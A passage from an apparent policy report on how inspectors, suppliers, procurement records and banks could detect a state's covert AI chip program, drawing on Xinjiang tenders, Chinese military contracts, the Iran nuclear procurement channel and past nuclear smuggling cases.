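A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once. If a factory processes 5,000 wafers a month, with 60 large AI chips on each, and 40 percent of the chips work, it produces 120,000 working chips a month. Outsiders can estimate the number of wafers from the machines the factory has bought, many of which come from a few foreign suppliers, but the share of chips that work is kept secret. If they know only that it lies between 30 and 50 percent, output could be anywhere from 90,000 to 150,000 chips a month. Over four months, the factory could produce 120,000 more chips than the middle estimate, which is enough to hide a program of 100,000 chips.

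Sales of high-bandwidth memory can narrow the estimate of how many AI chips a country could make. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so if the three main memory makers had sold a country 20 million gigabytes, its factories could complete at most 250,000 similar chips, however many processors they made. The true number could be higher if the state stockpiled memory before analysts began tracking sales, learns to make its own, or uses less memory per chip.

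Uncertainty about chips already made is a bigger problem. According to Epoch, the computing power of chips documented as smuggled equals about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made at home by the end of 2025, which implies about 1.1 million H100e from those two sources. A 10 percent error in that figure would be larger than the smaller covert program's total computing power.

Inspectors inside a factory could track chips much better than outside observers could. MIRI suggests that they install cameras, make spot checks and count parts at several stages of production. They would also need to watch the destruction of defective chips, because a factory could remove good chips as scrap. For example, if a factory made 300,000 chips a month, including defective ones, and reported that 40 percent worked when the true share was 45 percent, it could remove 15,000 good chips a month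 and have 100,000 within seven months.

For chips made before they arrived, inspectors would have to rely on the factory's own logs, its purchases of wafers and memory, and whatever its workers were willing to tell them. A state that prepared early could alter the logs, but it would find it harder to change the records of foreign companies that had sold it machines and materials.

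## Power, cooling and building contracts

Chips from a state's own factory may leave no record abroad, but they still need a building, electricity and cooling. The earlier estimate put the cost of these at about $1.7 billion for the smaller covert program. That money would go to many firms, most of which would keep records of what they sold and where they delivered it.

### What a training site buys

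For 100,000 H100e, the main purchases besides the servers would be roughly these, not counting spares:

| | One site | Each of 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 200 MW | 10 MW |
| Large transformers (100 MW each) | 2 | 0 |
| Small transformers (2.5 MW each) | 80 | 4 |
| Backup generators (2.5 MW each) | 80 | 4 |
| Chillers (3.5 MW of heat each) | 42 | 3 |
| Racks, with four servers in each | 3,125 | 157 |
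| Optical modules | 400,000 to 600,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 |

Optical modules turn electrical signals into light so servers can exchange data over glass fiber. A large cluster often has three layers of switches, which gives about three links per chip. Each link has a module at each end, so there are about six modules per chip, or about four if the shortest links use copper cable. Modules that serve two links would lower the count.

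Splitting the program among 20 sites removes the most conspicuous item in the table, the 100 MW transformer. Manufacturers build these to order, whereas factories, hospitals and housing estates all use the smaller transformers that each site would need. The state could also do without backup generators, because a training run saves its progress at intervals and a power cut loses only some hours of work.

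An analyst can judge each purchase by how specific it is to AI, how few firms make it, how long delivery takes, and whether the suspected state makes it domestically. The ratings below are rough judgments. The delivery times are approximate and apply to American buyers in the tight market of the mid-2020s. The last column uses China as the example.

| Purchase | Specific to AI? | Makers | Wait | Made in China? |
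|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | No | Dozens | Two to four years | Yes |
| Switchgear (breakers that control the current) | No | Many | Six to 18 months | Yes |
| Large backup generators | No | Perhaps ten or twenty | One to two years | Yes |
| Chillers | No | Dozens | Six to 12 months | Yes |
| Liquid cooling for servers | Mostly | Dozens | Three to 12 months | Yes |
| Fast optical modules | Partly | Dozens, with a few dominant | Three to 12 months | Yes |
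| Racks | No | Hundreds | Weeks | Yes |
| Construction | No | Thousands | One to two years | Yes |
| Maintenance | No | Many | Continuous | Mostly |

No purchase does well on all four tests. Large transformers have the longest waits, so an order could give monitors years of warning before a site opened, but transformers are not specific to AI. A state-owned grid company that orders hundreds of them could also pass two to the program without placing a new order. Fast optical modules are stronger evidence of AI. Cloud companies buy them too, but an AI cluster needs far more of them per server than an ordinary data center, and a Bitcoin mine that draws the same power needs hardly any.

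Liquid cooling is a good sign of Nvidia's latest systems, which use too much power per rack for air cooling, but it is less useful for detecting older chips such as H100s, whose servers are commonly air-cooled. A state with a hidden stock of H100s, which is already hard to detect through chip accounting, could therefore avoid buying liquid cooling, the type of cooling that points most clearly to AI.

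China could buy nearly everything in the table at home, from firms its government controls. A middle power would probably have to import the network equipment, and perhaps the large transformers and chillers. So these records are most useful for detecting programs in the states that would also have the most trouble paying for them.

### One buyer, several purchases

Hospitals buy chillers and backup generators, telephone companies buy racks and optical modules, and cold-storage warehouses buy chillers and transformers. If one company buys four small transformers, three chillers, 160 racks and 25,000 fast optical modules, an analyst can rule out those three kinds of buyer, and the equipment is probably for a data center of about 10 MW.

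Comparing the power and cooling capacities in the contracts provides another check, because servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Seven megawatts of computing equipment needs about seven megawatts of cooling. A steelworks could draw the same power, but its cooling system would be quite different.

These purchases are not independent clues, because every lawful new data center of this kind needs large chillers, generators, racks and optical modules. Suppose that 10,000 industrial buyers place orders in a year. Ten percent of them buy large chillers, 10 percent buy generators, 2 percent buy more than 100 racks, and 1 percent buy more than 10,000 fast optical modules. If these purchases were independent, only 0.02 buyers would be expected to order all four. The real number might be 50, and most of those buyers would be building lawful data centers. The combination becomes suspicious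 when the site is missing from the state's declaration, or when the buyer has no obvious use for a data center.

A local government department in Xinjiang, in northwestern China, bought goods that didn't fit its stated role. The department, in Hotan prefecture, was responsible for "vocational education" centers, but it bought more than 2,700 batons, a similar number of pepper-spray cans, 550 cattle prods and almost 1,400 pairs of handcuffs, according to Dawn's *Inside China's Xinjiang internment camps*. The same purchases would have been unsurprising from a police force. In a covert AI program, a similar mismatch might be an agricultural institute ordering 25,000 optical modules.

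A careful state would spread its orders among several front companies. Analysts would then need delivery addresses to connect the orders, and the suppliers are the most likely to have those addresses.

### What suppliers know

A supplier can learn more about a site after the sale. The order lists the buyer, the quantity and a delivery address, which may only be a warehouse. A warranty registration links a serial number to a date and often to the place where the machine runs. When a chiller or generator needs the maker's engineer to start it up or repair it, someone from outside the program enters the building and may see, for example, racks of servers in what was supposed to be a food warehouse.

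Maintenance matters most as evidence when a state bought everything before the agreement. If the smaller program had 500,000 optical modules and 1 percent failed each year, it would need 5,000 replacements a year. The state could stockpile spares, train its own repair crews and give up the warranties. That would deprive monitors of the maintenance records, but the program would have to handle difficult faults without the manufacturer's help.

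The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides a precedent for collecting this kind of information. After investigators exposed a nuclear smuggling network in 2004, the IAEA set up a program in which firms in cooperating countries voluntarily report suspicious inquiries about equipment with nuclear uses. These reports can reveal orders that firms refused, which leave no payment or customs entry. A request that seems ordinary to one firm may also alarm an agency that has heard of four similar ones. The IAEA can then compare the requests with what the state has declared.

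Voluntary reporting has gaps. A firm may want to protect its customers, and a buyer who expects questions can buy from a supplier in a country that doesn't take part. An AI version would also have to be selective. Transformer makers receive so many lawful orders for data centers that their reports would overwhelm inspectors, at least until an agreement slowed construction. Inspectors would do better to start with the makers of fast switches, optical modules and liquid cooling, and could tell them which quantities and kinds of buyer should raise questions.

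### Construction bids in Xinjiang

The other kind of record is the state's own procurement notices, which advertise for suppliers and announce who won the contracts. A government can leave these notices online even while it denies that the project exists. In early 2018 Chinese officials denied running camps for the political "re-education" of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and one consul general told a Kazakh news outlet that China had no such idea.

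Adrian Zenz, a researcher on China's ethnic policy, answered the denials with the government's own purchasing notices. His *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* (2018) counted 73 bids worth 682 million yuan, or about $108 million. His fuller version, *Thoroughly Reforming Them Towards a Healthy Heart Attitude* (2018), listed 78 bids worth about 755 million yuan. Zenz mostly counted notices that used the official phrases "transformation through education" or "legal system training". Only one notice dated from before August 2016, when a new party secretary took over the region, and nearly all appeared from March 2017 on, just as the mass detentions began.

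Many bid requests included features that no ordinary school needs. A district of Ürümchi sought bids for a 36,000-square-meter "vocational training" compound with a surrounding wall, a police station and a prison-style video intercom for family visits. Another buyer wanted cameras that left no blind spots.

Zenz then used satellite images to check whether the facilities described in the notices had been built. He drew on the work of Shawn Zhang, whom ChinaFile interviewed in *What Satellite Images Can Show Us about 'Re-education' Camps in Xinjiang*. The notice for a facility in Konashähär County, dated April 26, 2017, specified 26,855 square meters of floor space. Images showed fields in March, three buildings under construction in late May, and a finished compound with watchtowers in December. Its main buildings measured about 26,200 square meters, within 3 percent of the figure in the notice.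 At a second site, in Qaghiliq County, the eight large buildings measured 69,000 square meters, compared with 82,000 in the bid. Several smaller buildings made up part of the difference.

The images and the notice were much stronger evidence together than apart. The images showed that a compound existed, but only the notice gave its purpose, and the notice alone couldn't prove that anyone had built it. Baker and colleagues count both satellite images and open-source information among their supplements, but the Xinjiang case suggests that two supplements can sometimes establish a lot when they describe the same building.

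Zenz assumed that the bids covered only a fraction of the construction, because the authorities didn't put every project out to tender and turned some existing schools into camps. Some notices gave no price, and where one bid covered several facilities, he had to estimate the camp's share. His search also missed any facility that the authorities described in terms he didn't search for.

Most importantly, Zenz knew what to look for, because former detainees, relatives and reporters had described the camps before he collected the bids. He later told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he had compared state reports, budgets, bids and propaganda with one another and with witness accounts (Zenz, 2023). The bids confirmed and extended what others already suspected. An analyst looking for a covert program without witnesses or an official phrase to search for would face a far harder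 task.

### AI contracts in Chinese military records

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on 66,207 purchasing records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense firms issued between the end of March and the start of December 2020. The records included requests, calls for bids and 21,086 contract announcements. The researchers searched the titles of 18,354 public contracts for 14 broad terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and sorted the results with the help of an AI research assistant.

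CSET identified 343 AI-related contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public ones, and 273 suppliers. It reports that most of these suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and that only 8 percent were on American export-control or sanctions lists. A monitor who watched only the known defense firms would therefore have missed most of the suppliers.

Chinese engineers often use the terms for unmanned and autonomous systems interchangeably, which made the search harder, and many contract titles were too vague to classify. The full set of public contracts ranged from toilet seats to combat drones. Fedasiuk and colleagues did not claim to have every purchase from those months.

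They also found that the military marked about a quarter of all the records confidential or secret, including 52 percent of the notices that set out a technical requirement but only about 12 percent of the contract announcements. The military may be more secretive about its plans than its purchases. Or it may never announce its most sensitive contracts, even in a restricted form, in which case the 12 percent figure greatly understates the share of contracts that are secret.

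### What researchers could still find in 2025 and 2026

CSET's later studies used more recent notices but are harder for outsiders to check. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related technology that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The study doesn't cite individual requests because they were sensitive and, by the time it appeared, "no longer accessible online". CSET had put the raw data behind its 2021 report on a public website, but readers who wanted to check a finding in the 2026 study had to write to the researchers.

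The requests were still very detailed. They described tools for finding submarines, faking videos and predicting unrest abroad. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons system among them. They think the military gave so much detail because it wanted bids from commercial firms that had never worked for it.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) counts 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the military over the same two years, naming 1,560 winners, although a set of contracts from the first four months is missing. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. If the $1.7 billion for buildings, power and cooling were split evenly among 20 covert sites, each would cost $85 million, more than 300 times as much as the average contract.

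But such a notice might not have reached the dataset of McFaul and colleagues, who removed irrelevant purchases by discarding notices whose titles contained words such as "electricity", "air conditioner", "optical cable", "construction" or "maintenance". That filter makes sense in a study of who sells AI to the military, but someone looking for a hidden data center would want to start with the discarded notices.

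Companies that copy procurement notices as they appear have become more important because the originals now disappear. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on an archive that the data firm says contains more than 850,000 Chinese military procurement records since 2020. WireScreen found 177 records that named Nvidia's A100, a chip the United States barred from sale to China in 2022. But Costello, who led that work, reports that American chips were often hidden inside servers the records described as "domestic", so a search for the chip's name would miss them. Both firms sell access to their data, so they have a reason to stress how much it contains.

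Independent checks have also become harder. An analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reviewed six months of tenders from the Chinese military's procurement network and saw a shift toward Chinese-made hardware. Reuters reported in BusinessWorld that it found other notices showing demand for Huawei chips but couldn't verify all the tenders the analyst had seen. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, still used procurement documents in April 2026 to argue for tighter export controls.

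All of this work has found small purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that an Nvidia spokesman, asked about the military's tenders, said advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the notices mentioned. Nvidia wants to keep selling to China, but its point about scale is fair. The Chinese military either had no cluster of that size or didn't advertise for one.

### Would a secret program advertise?

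There is a strong case against expecting a covert program to appear in public tenders. A state publishes a tender to attract bidders and get a good price, but secrecy would matter more than price in a covert program. The state could invite three trusted firms to bid, or choose one without any competition. The absence of major weapons from CSET's 9,000 requests suggests that China already buys its most important systems in other ways.

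The people at the top of a secret program don't place most of its orders. In Xinjiang, the notices for re-education camps came largely from city and county offices. The Jamestown Foundation's *List of Government Bids Related to Re-Education Facilities* includes a county's 25-million-yuan notice for a wall, low-voltage wiring and a monitoring system, and a city's separate notices for a dining hall, electrical equipment and beds. Many of these notices also appeared on commercial websites that collect tenders. Some counties mentioned the camps in their published budget reports while diplomats were denying they existed. A builder or cooling contractor on a secret AI site would also have to find subcontractors, and might advertise out of habit.

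A rough calculation shows why this could matter. If a program needed 300 contracts and each had a 0.5 percent chance of producing a revealing notice, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78 percent

That figure depends on offices making mistakes independently. A single order from the capital to keep all the work off public websites could prevent most of those mistakes at once. The Xinjiang offices also seem to have had little idea that foreigners would read their notices, and governments have since had years to learn from the case. A covert program could also be more centralized, with 20 sites under one ministry instead of a campaign involving every county in a region.

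Even if a notice did appear, it would probably reveal less than those in Xinjiang, where officials wrote the purpose into the title. A subcontractor on a covert site might know only that Building 4 needs three chillers by June. An analyst would have to pick that notice out of tens of thousands and connect it with related ones.

A covert program run by a competent ministry would probably leave few useful tenders, but searching for them takes little enough effort to be worthwhile. If a real program had a 20 percent chance of leaving a notice that analysts recognized, finding nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which hardly lowers the suspicion. Finding a notice for an undeclared 10 MW computing hall, however, would be serious, and analysts could then check the address in satellite images.

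### Iran's procurement channel

Analysts who rely on tenders and supplier reports argue about what ambiguous purchases are for. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers reduced that problem by requiring advance approval. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, applied this rule to items on two lists kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. One list covers equipment made specially for nuclear work, and the other covers dual-use items such as carbon fiber, vacuum pumps and precise machine tools. Training, finance and technical help related to listed items also needed approval. A few sales, mainly for light-water reactors, were exempt.

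An approval went through these steps:

1. The exporter's government sent a proposal to the Security Council. It named the item, the seller, the Iranian buyer, the intended use and the place of use, and it included a certificate from the Iranian authorities.
2. A working group of the parties to the deal, including Iran, reviewed the proposal. Members had 20 working days to object and could ask for 10 more. Silence counted as consent.
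3. If nobody objected, the group recommended approval and the Security Council took the final decision.
4. After delivery, Iran had to let the IAEA visit the places where it used items from the nuclear list. For dual-use items, it had to let the exporting state check.

Because of the channel, investigators could establish a violation without finding out whether a vacuum pump bound for an Iranian company was for a dairy or a centrifuge hall. Any listed pump that arrived without approval was a violation. A legitimate dairy could buy the pump lawfully through the channel, so its failure to do so needed an explanation.

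An unapproved purchase still did not prove that the buyer had a secret weapons program. Exporters may not know the rules, and an impatient buyer may skip a process that takes six weeks. The lists also define many items by technical thresholds, so investigators might have to test a batch of carbon fiber to learn whether it needed approval. Suppose 5 percent of innocent buyers and 80 percent of covert ones avoided the channel. An unapproved purchase would then have a likelihood ratio of 16, whereas buying a pump might by itself have a ratio close to 1.

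An AI agreement could apply the same rule to chips, and to fast network switches, optical modules and liquid cooling above a set quantity, but it couldn't sensibly cover every transformer. The Iran channel dealt with only a few dozen proposals in its first years because it served one country under heavy sanctions. If each of the world's roughly 500 data centers above 10 MW placed 20 annual orders for listed equipment, a working group would have to read 10,000 proposals a year. The group might do better to approve each declared site once, set a limit on the equipment it may buy, and let suppliers deduct every order from that limit.

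Goods that a state makes for itself are a bigger obstacle. The channel covered only Iran's imports. For domestic production, the deal relied on inspectors, who had the right to monitor Iran's stock of certain centrifuge parts for 20 years. An AI agreement with China would have to rely mostly on inspections of domestic production, because Chinese factories make nearly everything on the list. Inspectors would need access to the order books of the Chinese firms that sell optical modules and liquid cooling, and a government that planned to cheat would try to keep some orders out of those books.

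The channel also depended on politics. The United States left the deal in 2018 and stopped taking part in the reviews, and fear of American sanctions discouraged many lawful sellers from trading with Iran at all. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany brought back the older UN sanctions over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. If an AI agreement broke down in a similar way, its members would disagree on which purchases needed approval, so a missing approval would no longer be evidence of a covert program.

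## Payments, banks and front companies

Without an approval system like Iran's, investigators have to learn about a foreign purchase from the companies that handled it, and these nearly always include a bank. Banks usually know less about the goods than the seller does, but most countries require them by law to identify their customers and report suspicious ones to the government.

### One order of servers, step by step

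Suppose a ministry wants 200 servers with eight H100s each for a covert program. At the smuggler's price of $50,000 per chip, the order costs $80 million. The ministry asks a state-owned trading house to handle it. The trading house sends money to a front company in a second country, which orders the servers from a distributor in a third country and pays in dollars.

| Who acts | What record arises | Who can obtain it |
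|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Internal approval, contract with the trading house, domestic transfer | The suspected state; an intelligence service with a source inside |
| Front company | Registration, orders, its own accounts | Anyone, if the register is public; the local police and tax office |
| Foreign distributor | Invoice, serial numbers, the buyer's statement about who will use the servers | The distributor's government; inspectors, if the agreement covers sales records |
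| Paying bank | File on the front company and its owners, payment order, sometimes an invoice | The bank's regulator; foreign police, if that country agrees to help |
| Bank that clears the dollars | Names of payer and recipient, their banks, the sum and the date | American regulators and investigators |
| Shipper | Packing list, customs declaration, delivery address | Customs offices on the route; sometimes open-source researchers, through trade databases |

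The ministry pays the trading house through a state bank in local currency, so no foreign bank sees that payment. A foreign bank can first notice something when the trading house funds the front company, whose bank sees a large sum arrive from abroad. If the front company has little other business, its bank has good reason to ask questions.

An established company would raise fewer questions than a shell company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, collects cases of *proliferation financing*, or payment for banned weapons programs. Its *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) describes some buyers who set up shell companies and others who form partnerships with existing local businesses. In May 2026, American authorities accused a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI effort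 of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. A bank would expect a company with such ties to buy servers.

What a bank learns about the goods depends on how the front company pays the distributor. With a letter of credit, the bank promises to pay the distributor when it receives certain documents, such as an invoice and shipping papers. Its staff can then read a description of the goods, though it may be false. With an open account, the distributor ships first and the front company pays later by ordinary transfer. FATF warns that the bank then gets no information about the goods, and that transfers generally include little information about the purpose of the payment.

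Dollar payments usually pass through an American bank, called a *correspondent bank*, where foreign banks keep dollar accounts. The correspondent bank has probably never dealt with the front company or the distributor, so it has no file on either. But its record of the payment gives American investigators evidence of a transaction between two foreign companies. If both companies have accounts at the same foreign bank, that bank can move the dollars between them on its own books, and no American bank needs to handle the payment.

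The shipper's delivery address is the record most likely to lead to a building, since bank records mostly identify companies. To trace the whole chain, an investigator would need documents from at least three countries, including the one suspected of running the program.

Some of the documents may no longer exist by the time anyone asks for them. An American bank that files a suspicious activity report has to keep the report and its supporting papers for five years. If an agreement took effect in 2032, banks might already have discarded the papers behind reports on chip purchases from 2025 and 2026. An inspectorate that wanted to find old chips would need governments to order banks to keep these papers well before it started work.

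### Working back from a known firm

Investigators often start with a company that someone has already caught and look for others connected to it, and they rarely start with the ministry.

Imagine that customs officers seize a shipment of servers from a company called Firm A. The company register lists its director, address, telephone number and date of formation. An analyst searches for other companies with the same details and finds that Firm B has the same director and Firm C has the same telephone number. Trade data show that Firm C imported 150 servers the previous year. The analyst can look up Firm C's owners and repeat the search with their names.

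Some shared details link companies much more reliably than others. If Firm A's registered address belongs to an agent that sets up companies, 4,000 other firms may use it, and nearly all of them will have no connection to Firm A. If Firm A's mobile number appears in only one other registration, analysts have one company to check. Common names also produce false matches, so analysts compare birth dates or identity numbers where the register includes them.

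To find the beneficial owner, the analyst follows the shareholdings upward. If the trading house owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns half of Firm C, the trading house indirectly owns 30 percent of Firm C. Many countries require a company to name only owners with more than 25 percent, so five partners with 20 percent each might not appear. In March 2025, the United States stopped requiring companies formed there to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Someone can also control a company without owning shares in it.

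The dates in a company register can be as useful as the names. FATF describes two French companies that bought American electronic components, which then passed through several other firms to a Russian company under American sanctions. France's financial intelligence office, Tracfin, had asked banks to watch the owner and his companies. It also flagged his wife, who had become manager of one company less than a month before the United States put him on its sanctions list. The banks filed suspicious activity reports, which helped investigators detect the case. They were looking for names the government had given them, which is much easier than finding an unknown front company among all their customers.

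The best-known public example of this method is the investigation of Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese trading company near the North Korean border. In 2016, C4ADS and the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a South Korean research institute, used company registers, customs data and shipping records to trace the business group it belonged to. Their report, *In China's Shadow*, found that the group had done about $532 million in trade with North Korea between 2011 and 2015. The sales included about $250,000 of aluminum oxide, a dual-use item.

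On September 26, 2016, American prosecutors announced charges against Dandong Hongxiang and four Chinese citizens. They alleged that the company had used front companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, the Seychelles and Hong Kong to make dollar payments for a North Korean bank under sanctions. They also asked a court to seize money in 25 Chinese bank accounts. Because the dollars had passed through American banks, prosecutors could trace payments that C4ADS could not see. American officials had reportedly raised the company with Beijing weeks earlier, so it is unclear how much the public research contributed to the charges.

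Investigators used the records to find a supply network, but the weapons program was already known because North Korea had been testing nuclear weapons openly since 2006. Dandong Hongxiang also did not hide its trade with North Korea, so researchers had an obvious place to start. A company buying chips for a covert program would have no reason to disclose its customer.

### What banks report

The United States has made the clearest public attempt to get banks to look for illegal exports. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked banks to put the code FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS in any suspicious activity report about goods that might be going to Russia illegally. The code let analysts find these reports among the several million that American firms file each year.

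FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* found 333 reports with the code between June 28, 2022 and July 12, 2023. They described almost $1 billion of suspicious activity, an average of about $3 million per report. The total is uncertain because it includes attempted and unpaid transactions, and some reports amended or continued earlier ones. The earliest transactions dated from April 2016.

In one case, an American maker of parts for fluid systems received payments from Russia until October 2022, then began receiving them from a company in Central Asia. In other cases, the bank noticed that a company's trading partners had nothing to do with its line of business. The bank often didn't know exactly what the company was exporting, so its staff inferred the likely goods from invoices, shipping papers or the company's industry.

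FinCEN says the reports started new investigations, helped existing ones and contributed to seizures of goods. It doesn't say how many of the 333 reports proved correct or how many illegal exports the banks missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from these figures.

The Russian cases were also easier to detect than a covert program would be. Many of the suspicious customers had traded with Russia before the invasion, and banks noticed them partly because the companies paying them suddenly changed. A front company set up for a single chip order would have no such history. At the smuggler's price, 100,000 H100s would cost $5 billion, about five times the total in a year of these reports. Banks usually notice $3 million at a time, so they would have many chances to catch part of such a purchase, but they could easily treat each part as a separate commercial case.

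In November 2023, the two agencies added a code, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, for illegal exports to the rest of the world. Their notice, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), lists AI chips and graphics processors among the technologies banks should examine. Its warning signs include a customer who won't name the final user, goods that don't fit the buyer's business, a civilian buyer whose address is a military site, and a customer who pays far more than the market price.

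A bank would struggle to use the last sign against chip smugglers. An $80 million transfer doesn't show how many chips it paid for, and an invoice could list 2,560 chips instead of 1,600, which would make the price look normal.

FATF reports that American banks have used the global code less than the Russian one. It attributes this mainly to the breadth of the restrictions on Russia and Belarus, which makes suspicious payments easier to recognize. A bank can be suspicious of nearly any payment for electronics going to Russia, while most payments for electronics going to Malaysia are lawful. Under an AI agreement that covered only a few kinds of equipment, most electronics payments would also be lawful, so banks would find the suspicious ones harder to recognize.

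Suppose banks handle a million payments to electronics sellers each year and 100 of them are for a covert program. A screening system that flags 80 percent of the covert payments and 1 percent of the others would produce 80 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Investigators would have to check about 126 alerts to find each correct one. They could do that for an $80 million server order, but probably not for every small payment.

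Banks also tend to check payments after the money has moved. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) reminds them that they may not finance an export they know breaks the rules, and that knowing includes being aware of a high probability of a violation. But BIS doesn't expect banks to examine every payment for warning signs in real time. It recommends real-time checks only for payments likely to involve exports, and only against certain lists of restricted companies and people. A new front company wouldn't be on those lists, so its first payment would normally go through, and the servers might reach the covert site before the bank filed a report.

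Controls are often weaker outside the United States. FATF judged only 16 percent of assessed countries to be highly or substantially effective at enforcing the UN's financial sanctions against weapons programs. The share was 45 percent among its 38 assessed members and 10 percent among the other 156 countries. Nearly a third of countries didn't mention suspicious activity reports when FATF asked how they detected proliferation financing. A buyer looking for a country with weak controls in which to set up a front company would therefore have many to choose from, although a distributor might be suspicious of a large server order from a country with few data centers.

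FATF also found that successful prosecutions remained rare in 2025, for many of the same reasons it had given in 2010. These cases can also move slowly. In January 2024, American prosecutors charged four Chinese citizens with using front companies to send electronics to Iran's military from 2007 to 2020.

### Guidance on AI chips

Newer American guidance deals directly with AI chips, but it is for sellers. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs. One is a customer who never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted them. Others are an unknown installation address and a data center whose operator can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers. BIS also advises sellers to check when a customer was formed and who owns it, and to visit the site or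 send an independent auditor.

Several of these signs would expose crude front companies, such as the alleged one in the Super Micro case, which had nowhere to put its servers. But the AI industry is so new that many lawful buyers show some of the same signs. A seller who refused every customer formed after October 2022 would have turned away Elon Musk's company xAI, which was formed in March 2023 and was soon buying chips by the tens of thousands.

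BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of advanced chips. Each of the 20 covert sites in the earlier estimate would have about 7 megawatts of computing equipment, so they would fall below this threshold. Sellers should pay more attention to buyers who ask for similar quantities at several addresses, though an individual seller may not see this pattern if the buyer uses several distributors.

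Banks still have no separate code for marking AI chip cases in their reports to FinCEN. FinCEN's list of codes, last updated in July 2026, includes new ones for student aid fraud and for human trafficking around the World Cup, but chip cases come under the global export code. A separate code would be easy to create and would let analysts find the relevant reports quickly, but it wouldn't help banks recognize chip purchases. For that, chip sellers would have to share information with banks, such as the names of customers whose orders they had refused.

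The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describes a March 2026 indictment of two Americans and a Chinese citizen who allegedly bought restricted chips for China through a front company in Thailand.

### Did money reveal secret nuclear programs?

Nuclear programs are the closest historical comparison to a covert AI program, because states hid them from one another and had to buy specialized equipment abroad. In the best-known cases, payments helped investigators work out who had supplied a program but seldom revealed that it existed.

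In the late 1980s, Iraq paid for much of its foreign purchases with loans from the Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, an Italian state-owned bank. The branch lent Iraq more than $4 billion, mostly without proper authorization. Roughly half was for industrial equipment, and much of the rest was for food and farm goods. Some of the money went to Matrix Churchill, a British machine-tool maker that an Iraqi-controlled company had bought in 1987. By the end of that year, British officials had intelligence that its machines were going to Iraqi arms factories.

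In 1989 two bank employees told the American authorities about the loans, and the FBI raided the Atlanta branch that August. Western governments knew about the bank and an important part of the buying network 17 months before the Gulf War. They still missed the main part of Iraq's uranium enrichment program, which used large electromagnets to separate the uranium needed for a bomb. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and later abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. Iraq made much of the equipment itself, and some of the parts it ordered abroad looked like ordinary heavy ironwork.

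American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war started in January 1991. Inspectors later identified more than 20. After the war, an Iraqi defector told the United States about the electromagnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away in June 1991. Investigators had traced a weapons-buying network through the loans before the war, but they understood how the loans related to the enrichment program only afterwards.

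An analyst of covert AI programs could make the same mistake by watching only for Nvidia chips. The analyst could see a state's whole foreign buying network and still miss a cluster built from older or domestic chips.

Payments were also hard to interpret in the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of the money never went through a bank. According to a Malaysian police report from 2004, Iran paid about $3 million in cash for two containers of centrifuge parts in the mid-1990s, delivered to a Dubai apartment in two briefcases. The network also ordered parts for Libya from a Malaysian engineering company under a contract worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million). A bank would have seen a Dubai trading firm pay a Malaysian factory for metal components, and the company itself said it thought the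 parts were for the oil and gas industry.

American and British spies had infiltrated the network by the time authorities stopped a ship carrying its centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in February 2004 that the two countries' intelligence services had spent several years identifying the network's agents, front companies, factories and finances. They used financial information, but he gave spies the main credit. From what is public, information about payments mostly helped the services understand a network that informants had already revealed to them.

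Purchases gave an early warning of Pakistan's enrichment program, in which A. Q. Khan played a leading role. In 1978 Pakistan ordered British-made inverters, which control the speed of electric motors and can run centrifuges. A middleman who had lost the business reportedly tipped off a British member of parliament, whose questions drew attention to the order. The warning came from a specialized item and an aggrieved businessman, and a bank probably would not have noticed anything.

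Syria's reactor was even harder to find by tracing payments. North Korea helped Syria build it near the Euphrates from about 2001, and Israel destroyed it on September 6, 2007. American intelligence officials said in 2008 that photographs taken inside the building had been crucial to identifying it. Israel had reportedly copied them from a Syrian official's computer.

The IAEA later asked Syria about its purchases of pumps, graphite and barite, a mineral used to block radiation. Syria replied that the pumps were for water treatment, the graphite for steelmaking and the barite for hospitals. Each explanation was at least possible. The purchases did not reveal the reactor. Together they looked much more suspicious once people knew about the building, and they then supported the case that it was a reactor.

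These cases may make financial evidence look weaker than it is. Governments rarely announce that a bank record led them to a secret site, because that would warn others. Export officials may also have stopped some programs early by refusing licenses, and those programs wouldn't become famous. The Iraqi case is still strong evidence that investigators can know a great deal about a state's purchases and miss its most important project.

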